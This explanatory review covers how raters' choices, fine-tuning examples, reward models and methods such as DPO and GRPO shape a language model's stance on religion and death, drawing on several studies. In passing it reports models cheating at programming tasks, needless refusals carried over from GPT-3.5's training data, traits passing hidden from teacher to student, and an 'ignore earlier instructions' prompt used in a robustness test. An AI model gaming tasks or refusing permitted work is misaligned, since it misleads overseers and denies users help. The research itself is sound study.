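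Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone, and judged it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. The comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the raters' reasons and how much from the general statements. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics and safety more.

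An explanation such as "a chatbot shouldn't promise this" would remove much of the doubt about why a rater rejected the consoling reply about the father. But raters don't always write down their real reasons. A rater who rejected that reply because she thinks heaven is a fairy tale may write that the other one was "more balanced", because that sounds better. Scoring principles by how well they predict choices also favours reasons that apply to many prompts, so "be clear" will predict far more choices than "don't speak for the dead".

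### Preferences that a dataset can measure

All of this assumes that the two answers a rater sees differ in the relevant way, and often they don't. If both replies to the grieving daughter had been variations on "grief takes time", a devout rater and an atheist would have had no religious reason to choose differently.

A measurable preference is a difference that actually occurs between the candidate answers in a dataset, so that raters can favour one side of it. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which answers they choose. The distinction matters when a dataset contains no sign that raters care about religion. They may have been indifferent, or evenly divided, or they may never have had the choice. (Researchers can now estimate both kinds of preference automatically with sparse autoencoders, which break text down into interpretable features.)

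A little algebra makes the problem plain. Suppose a rater's reward for an answer depends on only two things:

r = w·f + v·c

Here f is 1 if the answer assumes religious faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much the rater likes or dislikes that. The number c measures how clearly the answer is written, and v is how much the rater cares about clarity. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of the two answers:

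r(A) − r(B) = w·(f_A − f_B) + v·(c_A − c_B)

If neither answer assumes faith, f_A − f_B is zero and w has no effect on the choice. A believer with w = 3 and an atheist with w = −3 will choose A equally often, as long as they care equally about clarity. Collecting a million more pairs of this kind would give an excellent estimate of v but no information about w, so the trained model would keep whatever leaning it had before.

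### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues conducted the Community Alignment study mainly to find out how often this happens in practice. They began with 60 everyday prompts, ranging from "Who were the Normans?" to "Help me talk to my mom." The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose among four answers to each.

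One of the four was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The other three expressed different values. For 70% of the prompts, they varied along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, with one answer at each end and a balanced one between them. For the rest, they contrasted individualism with collectivism, or different views of gender roles. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each axis.

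In every country the scores were spread widely around the middle, with a substantial share of people in each corner of the map. The countries looked much alike, even though they lie far apart on the World Values Survey's own map. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were about ordinary tasks, not God or abortion.

They then had 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write their own answers to the prompts. GPT-4o judged every answer against the balanced one that people had seen. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both axes. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

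A preference dataset depends on the set of answers each rater sees. Developers usually produce this set by running the same model several times and relying on the randomness in its choice of words to make the answers differ. Zhang and colleagues found that 60 to 80% of sets of four answers contained no traditional answer, or no survival answer. Their averages across models are slightly different, with only 15% of sets including a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the words more than the values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

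### Learning from a narrow set of answers

The researchers then tested whether training could still teach a model the missing values. They used the prompts from PRISM, which they describe as the most diverse open preference dataset. Its answers come from 21 models. They had GPT-4o, rather than PRISM's human raters, pick whichever answer best fitted a given set of values, such as traditional values. This simulated a rater who applies those values consistently and cares about nothing else. If a model can't learn the values from those choices, it is unlikely to learn them from the choices of real people, who also care about length, tone and accuracy.

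They ran the experiment with three sets of candidate answers. One came from sampling Llama 3.3 70B four times, and another was PRISM's original answers. For the third, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They then trained models on each set and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimisation.

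| Value to be learned | One model, sampled four times | PRISM's original answers | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

A rater who always chose the most traditional answer would thus have barely changed the model, even with answers from 21 models to choose from. PRISM's answers did allow some learning of survival and self-expression values, so "failure" is a little strong there. But asking one model for diverse answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models independently, raising the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. Other training methods showed broadly the same pattern, with a few exceptions. For example, the diverse set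 didn't help when the researchers merely showed the smaller Llama model ten examples of survival-minded answers.

The request for diversity also changed GPT-4o's answers about procrastination. One new reply suggested that chatting might be another way to delay and recommended starting with five minutes of work. Another said "Life isn't all about productivity". The two replies reflect different ideas of a good life, so a rater who chooses between them can express one of those ideas.

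Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately diverse answers and one default answer. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree as well as which answer they prefer overall.

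### How far the results reach

The evidence that sampled answers lack variety is stronger than the evidence about what people want. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Although it was only one of four options, Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave that side two answers and the other side one. That was sensible, but the imbalance can't explain why people in three countries chose the same answer more than half the time. Many may simply have liked how it was written. Including it shifted people's scores towards self-expression but didn't change the balance between traditional and secular-rational values.

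The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. Someone who saw 20 prompts would have seen about 14 on the Inglehart–Welzel axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly divided. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would be left with about three per axis. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, so even people who picked at random would have spread widely around the middle, and every country would have looked alike. Some of the variety is presumably real, since a smaller, earlier study, which let participants write their own ideal answers, also found differences along these axes. But the 41% figure probably reflects some noise as well as values that the models fail to serve.

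The researchers prompted Llama to write the answers that people chose from, then picked the ones that seemed most distinct and equally plausible. A traditional answer in the study is therefore a model's version of one, and a devout participant may have rejected it because it didn't sound like anything a believer would say. The remedy of asking a model for diverse values raises the same worry, because raters see only the range of values that the model associates with that phrase. That range may leave out the way a Pentecostal or a Theravada Buddhist would speak to the bereaved.

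GPT-4o's judgements were imperfect too, matching the researchers' labels for 80 to 91% of the survey answers, depending on language and axis. On PRISM's prompts, they were 86% accurate on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 78% accurate on the other. These errors matter less in the training experiment, because GPT-4o both chose the answers and marked the results. Even if its judgements of traditional values were somewhat wrong, the experiment still tested whether a model could learn to match them from the available answers, and with sampled answers it mostly couldn't.

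The two axes are a more serious limitation for questions about death and God. The judge's definition of traditional values combined religion with family ties, respect for authority and national pride, so an answer that told a user to listen to her parents could count as traditional without mentioning faith. Even after the rise from 15% to 60%, the share of sets that included a religious answer could still be far below 60%. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the axes capture all human values. They argue that a dataset that misses even these two broad differences is likely to miss finer ones, which seems right, but they offer only examples as evidence that the remedy recovers the finer ones.

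The new dataset may also contain few people in mourning. When the researchers had Llama write the preset prompts, they told it to avoid sensitive topics, including mental and emotional health. The instructions did encourage raters to raise religion or family in conversations of their own. Zhang and colleagues use the choice between a religious condolence and a secular one to explain why diverse answers matter, but that choice would then appear in the data largely when a rater happened to bring up a death.

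## Absorption: how training turns choices into a stance

Training doesn't pass raters' choices on to users in the same proportions. The following calculation, an illustration with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular condolence to the faith one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a constant β. The best model under this penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two possible replies, this gives:

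P(secular) / P(faith) = [P₀(secular) / P₀(faith)] × exp(gap / β)

P₀ is a reply's probability before this stage of training. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that starts by giving each reply half the time ends up giving the secular one about 98% of the time. Four in ten raters chose the faith reply, but only about one mourner in sixty would receive it. The reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly. The majority grows because, with a weak penalty, training favors giving the higher-scoring reply almost every time. With β at 1, the model would match the raters' 60/40 split.

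Now suppose that 60% of raters favour the faith reply, but the starting model gives it only 5% of the time. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 58 gives about 3 to 1, so the trained model gives the faith reply about 75% of the time. The model's original habit still lowers the result, which would have been 98% from an even start. A stronger penalty gives that habit more weight. With β at 0.5, the faith reply would rise only from 5% to 11%.

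Real training involves many possible replies and usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the percentages aren't predictions. The calculation also takes the starting model's habits as given and assumes that the reward model has learned only from raters.

### Example answers come first

Much of the starting model's stance comes from supervised fine-tuning, according to *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics, including abortion, the death penalty, and religion and spirituality. Each copy answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these judgements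 to get the model's stance on each topic. Two of them checked 100 cases by hand and found 92% agreement. Because the models wrote freely, the results avoid the forced-choice problem of questionnaires.

Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and by a lot. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models were copying their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A developer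 who used WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions would also have taught it GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. They report minimal change or none. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback raised the supportive share by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. But "minimal" understates the change on climate action, where support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. That is more than Alpaca had moved the small Llama model on immigration.

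Still, the generally small changes have a convincing explanation. In most pairs in these datasets, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the datasets contain little measurable preference for one stance over another.

With ordinary datasets, an assistant's worldview seems to come more from the example answers used in fine-tuning than from raters' preferences. The people or models who wrote those answers may never have compared them with any alternative.

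### Pairs built to disagree

To find out whether the datasets or the methods were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in stance. A large Qwen model answered 9,453 prompts twice, once as a strong supporter of some value and once as a strong opponent. The researchers then trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as chosen and another with the opposing ones. The table shows the results on religion and spirituality for two models that had been fine-tuned on WildChat. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers taking the stance that training rewarded.

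| Method | Llama 3 3B, support rewarded | Llama 3 3B, opposition rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, support rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +1 | +5 | −6 | 0 |
| DPO | +43 | +38 | +49 | +17 |
| SimPO | +9 | 0 | +7 | −1 |

DPO could therefore change a stance on religion considerably when the paired responses differed enough in stance. The other two methods changed it little even with those pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the methods' objectives, and in PPO's case to the KL penalty. They confirmed that weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But DPO also ran with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) twenty times that of the other two. These are recommended settings for each method, so the comparison is a guide to what developers can expect in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the objectives.

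"Support for religion and spirituality" is also a broad category. It could include both an answer that defends people's freedom to worship and one that says God exists, although only the second takes a side on a contested existential question.

### What the reward model already favours

The calculation also assumed that the reward comes only from raters. But a reward model is built from a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it keeps some of that model's leanings. The researchers gave ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model can score any reply, so they had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They compared the scores for words about agency, such as "success"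 and "capability", with those for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. One developer trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, and the Gemma model still gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, both after pretraining alone and after instruction training.

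Preference data reduced the difference slowly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 pairs. Models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

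Probably few of the raters behind these datasets were asked directly whether love or freedom matters more to a good life. Where their choices provide little evidence, the reward model presumably relies on what it learned from web text. Pretraining can then affect the result twice, through the starting model's habits and through the scores meant to correct them. However, a reward model that gives a high score to "Love" as a one-word answer may not prefer warmer condolences to a widow.

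### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The most detailed test of how majorities grow comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They built training sets in which every example concerned a disagreement between two groups of Americans, rather than using ordinary preference data. They drew on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The religion questions were chosen for dividing evangelicals from everyone else, so they need not be about God, and "everyone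 else" includes Catholics as well as atheists.

The researchers trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and held back the other half. For each comparison, they made eleven versions of the training data, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2) and used five training paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there, and the others added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the batch average. In the main experiment, only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture.

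Two scores summarise the results. The agreement score is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's most common answer. At 0.5, the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score is how much further A lies from 0.5 than the training mixture does. If 60% of the training answers are evangelical and A is 0.75, amplification is 15 points.

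On questions covered in training, the imbalance grew in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and comparison. The table shows amplification, in points, for the religion comparison, averaged over the three models.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.8 | −3.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.6 | −2.9 |
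| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +6.3 | −5.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +15.8 | −6.2 |

Training paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO stops learning when all the answers in a batch are the same, whereas DPO always has a chosen and a rejected answer to push apart. When 60% of the answers in the mixture were evangelical, Llama's agreement score was 0.71 after fine-tuning alone and 0.75 when DPO came last. Those are clear increases, but far below the 98% in the idealised calculation.

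The agreement score exaggerates some of the growth because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly on every question would give the majority's answer every time and score 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but didn't disappear. In the party comparison, it also persisted when they mixed the opinions with five times as many ordinary exam questions.

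Even when the figure for the held-back questions is negative, the models still moved towards whichever group supplied more of the answers, especially as its share went from 30 to 70%, but they moved less than the mixture did. Asking the models to reason before answering also weakened the effect. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning to support each training answer used in fine-tuning and DPO. The models' agreement scores then roughly followed the mixture instead of exceeding it, so the models still favoured the larger group.

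One robustness check makes these results harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect mostly reversed too, so that models trained on more of a group's answers agreed with that group less. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which option numbers to pick. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelical answer had the higher number, so a model could look more evangelical by favouring high numbers. The experiment is good evidence that training can enlarge an imbalance in its data, but much weaker evidence that the models acquired anything like an evangelical outlook. It also didn't test how the models would respond to someone who needed consoling.

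### Undoing a stance

The effect of balanced data on a model that already leans one way depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues tested this in the party comparison on eleven models whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every model back to equal agreement with both parties, at a mixture that varied by model between 40 and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. With DPO, the most Republican Llama model needed about 70% Democratic answers to reach rough balance.

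The formula for the two condolences explains this. If raters split evenly, the gap in reward is zero, exp(0) is 1, and DPO leaves the starting odds unchanged, while fine-tuning on a balanced set of examples teaches the model to give both answers equally often. With β at 0.1, the formula implies that 57% of raters would have to prefer the faith reply to shift a model from 95% secular replies to an even split. The experiment suggests the real figure can be higher. The learning rate probably matters here as well, because it was forty times higher for fine-tuning than for DPO.

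Combining DPO and GRPO made a stance even harder to remove. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored balance for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models. This training order had amplified imbalances least in the main experiment, so a method that adds little to an imbalance may also preserve an existing one.

Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. The researchers told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Some of the Llama models had ended up Democratic after two stages. Of these, the ones that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of their Democratic answers, while the ones that had leaned Democratic from the start switched 14%.

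### Stances in unrelated data

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to the student even when the answers have nothing to do with opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, exam subjects and school mathematics. They trained three students on those answers and compared the students' opinions.

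On average, students of opposite teachers differed in the expected direction, whichever set of questions they had learned from, and most clearly when the teachers differed on religion. The teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on covered questions, while the students' were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, depending on the student. In the researchers' other experiments, repeating the training with a new random seed typically shifted agreement by 1 to 8 points, so the transfer is visible across many students but would be hard to detect in any one of them.

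A related effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Liu and colleagues also used LoRA to train their students. They repeated the amplification experiment with full fine-tuning and found an even stronger effect, but they didn't repeat the distillation experiment, so the distillation results may depend on LoRA.

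Human raters might leave a similar trace. If Chilean and British raters prefer different answers to questions about cooking or travel, a model trained on their choices could conceivably pick up Chilean or British views on religion. In a small experiment to test this, researchers used PRISM ratings from conversations on neutral subjects only, taking about 600 choices per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on each country's choices with DPO, then asked all four copies questions from international opinion surveys.

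No copy matched its own country's opinions reliably better than it matched the others'. The Chilean and Mexican copies did slightly worse on their own countries, though within the margin of error. The choices did affect style a little, with the American copy using more colons and the British one more question marks. The model had only half a billion parameters and was trained on few choices, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect, but it gives no reason to think that a model picks up a rater's religious views from her preferences about travel advice.

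### Which stage teaches what

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation usually changes a model's stances little, while Liu and colleagues found that it can amplify a majority view. The results differ mainly because of the preference pairs used. In ordinary datasets, both answers in a pair tend to take the same stance, so the reward gap on that stance is close to zero and the model keeps its earlier stance. Liu and colleagues used pairs in which the two answers always disagreed, so training could amplify even a modest majority. DPO also moved stances sharply in Bhatia and colleagues' study when the paired answers took different stances.

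Fine-tuning may also dominate in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. They closely matched the released models, which had also gone through the later stages of training, on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating at programming tasks and other misbehaviour. The tests did not cover religion or death, and the researchers caution against extending the result to other companies' models. But if supervised fine-tuning determines whether a model cheats, it could well determine how the model talks about death too.

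Even then, it wouldn't be easy to remove a stance by filtering the examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who deleted every example reply that treats death as final might therefore find that the model still treats it that way, perhaps because the assumption also shapes replies that never mention it, or because the model learned it in pretraining.

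The reply a grieving user gets may depend less on the raters than on whoever wrote the example condolences. If an older assistant wrote them, the new one will probably console people in the same way, much as GPT-3.5's refusals carried over through WildChat. Raters can change that if they compare religious and secular replies often enough. The size of their majority, the strength of the penalty and the training method then determine how often a mourner in the minority still gets the reply that suits them.

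## Auditing: how to find the philosophy in a dataset

Before training on raters' choices, a developer can check whether the raters ever compared religious replies with secular ones. But reading every pair is impractical. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, has about 169,000 pairs, which would take about 350 eight-hour days to read at one a minute. So researchers have automated most of the reading by sorting answers under a list of values, having a language model write principles that would explain the choices, or searching for recurring differences between answers. Others skip the dataset and test the reward model trained on it.

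### Sorting by a fixed list of values

The most direct approach is to choose a list of values and count how often each appears. To build their list for *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine philosophy and ethics journals for "human value", kept 120 articles, noted the main value each one discussed, and grouped those values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF. The team trained a small language model on these labels to classify the rest of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. People checked 500 of the model's labels and judged 84% correct.

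The table shows the two most common categories overall and the rarest, as percentages of each dataset.

| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Information seeking | 31.7 | 31.8 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

None of the seven categories is about religion, death or the meaning of life. The word "spiritual" appears once, in the description of "well-being and peace", which lists values such as joy, fitness and nutrition but not faith. Only 5.9% of the hand-labelled conversations were in this category, and the classifier was worse at recognising it than almost any other category. A conversation about what happens after death would probably count as "wisdom and knowledge", whether the assistant promised heaven or said that the brain stops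 working.

The labels mostly describe a conversation's topic, not the position the assistant takes. In one example labeled justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?"

The figures for chosen and rejected answers are nearly identical partly because the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, so they don't show that raters are indifferent to these values. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens. If it kept the beginning of each conversation, as such software normally does, it often didn't reach the reply that raters were judging. For the other two datasets, the analysis used only one answer to each question, so it can't show which values raters preferred.

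Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mainly Western and that another list might give different results. An auditor could easily write a list that includes "treats death as final" and "assumes a God". Such a list would work well for assumptions the auditor already suspects but miss any that nobody had thought to include.

### Writing down the principles behind the choices

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to produce choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this by starting with the choices and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

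maximise agreement( p₀, p(c) ), where c has at most n principles

Here p₀ is the set of choices raters made, and p(c) is the set of choices a language model makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply. The method discards principles that don't help predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

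The method can recover preferences that the language model doesn't share. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, so that the rejected answer counted as the winner. On pairs held back for testing, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 34% of the time when using its own judgement, and 61% when it followed a constitution extracted from other reversed pairs. An auditor might therefore be able to detect a preference for religious answers even with a secular-leaning model.

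The researchers also tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 pairs. One was to choose the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". In PRISM, it applied to 46% of pairs and matched the rater's choice in 58% of those. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, it applied to 10% of pairs and matched the visitor's choice in 41% of those. Arena's visitors preferred a definitive stance without nuance more often than PRISM's raters, who chose it about half the time. A model trained on PRISM could therefore learn to be more guarded about God than one trained on Arena. But the two datasets also cover different topics, so this isn't clear evidence that Arena's visitors are more opinionated.

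The 10% rule can hide principles about existential questions. If only 3% of the prompts concern death, a principle such as "leave room for an afterlife" will be missing from the audit even if raters follow it every time. Lowering the threshold brings back rules that are too narrow to be useful. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found one that favoured engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. A better solution is to run the method only on prompts about death, where a principle about the afterlife would easily pass the threshold.

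A constitution also leaves open what to do when its principles conflict, as honesty and comfort can in a reply to the grieving daughter. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in two ways. One gave a language model the whole list, and the other took a vote from each principle. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model predicted raters' choices somewhat better than the vote did, perhaps because it was also applying criteria that weren't on the list.

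The same study found that different language models can extract very different constitutions from one dataset. When DeepSeek v3.1 analysed PRISM, its principles included showing that the assistant understood the user's concern and considering relationships. GPT-4o mini's principles included inviting the user to say more and focusing on "philosophical rather than personal narratives". Used as constitutions, both lists correctly predicted about 66% of raters' choices. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because their accuracy was so close, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. But it means that a plausible, fairly accurate explanation of what raters want may be only one of several.

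An auditor should therefore run the method with more than one model and trust the principles that recur. Even those principles only correlate with the raters' choices, so they might not be the raters' reasons, as Findeis and colleagues point out. A constitution also can't show that raters never saw a religious answer, since it explains only the choices they made.

### Discovering differences without a list

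In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first find how the answers in a dataset differ, and only then look at which ones raters chose.

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ:

d = e(A) − e(B)

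The record is accurate but unreadable, so a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild it from a limited set of recurring features. The researchers allowed 32 features for each dataset, with an average of four active per pair. One feature might be strongly positive when only A uses bullet points, strongly negative when only B does, and zero when both or neither do.

To name a feature, GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which it is especially strong and describes how the two answers differ. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's actual values. None of the steps so far uses the raters' choices, so a developer could check the list of preferences the dataset can measure before paying any raters.

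The last step estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

P(A chosen) = σ( α + β·z + γ·ℓ )

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Raters often favour longer answers, so without ℓ, a feature common in longer answers would look popular in its own right. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the average difference in an answer's chance of being chosen when it has more of the feature than the other answer. The table lists the features closest to existential questions.

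| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Discusses religion neutrally and on topic | +9 | 6% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
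| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 | 27% |

PRISM's raters seem to have wanted the assistant to engage with religion without preaching. They marked it down for pressing an opinion, and more heavily for declining to give one. HH-RLHF's raters disliked uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid it even when it is justified. PRISM's raters also penalised uncertainty when it took the place of an answer, so the two datasets differ less than they first appear to. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with evasions such as "What makes you ask?", so the 14 points don't show how raters judged a direct but uncertain answer to a question about the afterlife, such as "Nobody can tell you that for certain."

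The religion figure is also ambiguous. Raters might have preferred a neutral discussion of religion to a sermon, or to a refusal. PRISM's answers often differed in whether they engaged with the topic, so the 9 points may partly reflect a preference for answers over refusals.

Spiritual reflections carry a large penalty in Community Alignment, perhaps because they appeared where nobody had asked for them rather than because raters dislike spirituality. The same raters marked down answers about environmental sustainability even more heavily, by 34 points, although three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability tended to come up unprompted, for example in an answer to someone who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event. If spiritual reflections lost for the same reason, a reward model could learn to penalise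 them in general, even in an answer to a widow who would welcome them.

Raters also disagreed about this feature more than about most others, and their reactions varied with their politics and education. The estimated spread between individuals implies that roughly one in nine preferred the spiritual answers, a minority that a single average hides.

Movva and colleagues measured how well these features predict raters' choices using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across the datasets, the features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The gap was small in PRISM (0.67 against 0.72) but larger in HH-RLHF (0.59 against 0.79), where the list of features left out most of what the reward model had learned about the raters' choices.

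Other evidence suggests that the features are meaningful. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices, and 60% of a sample of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Of the method's 50 features, 43 predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

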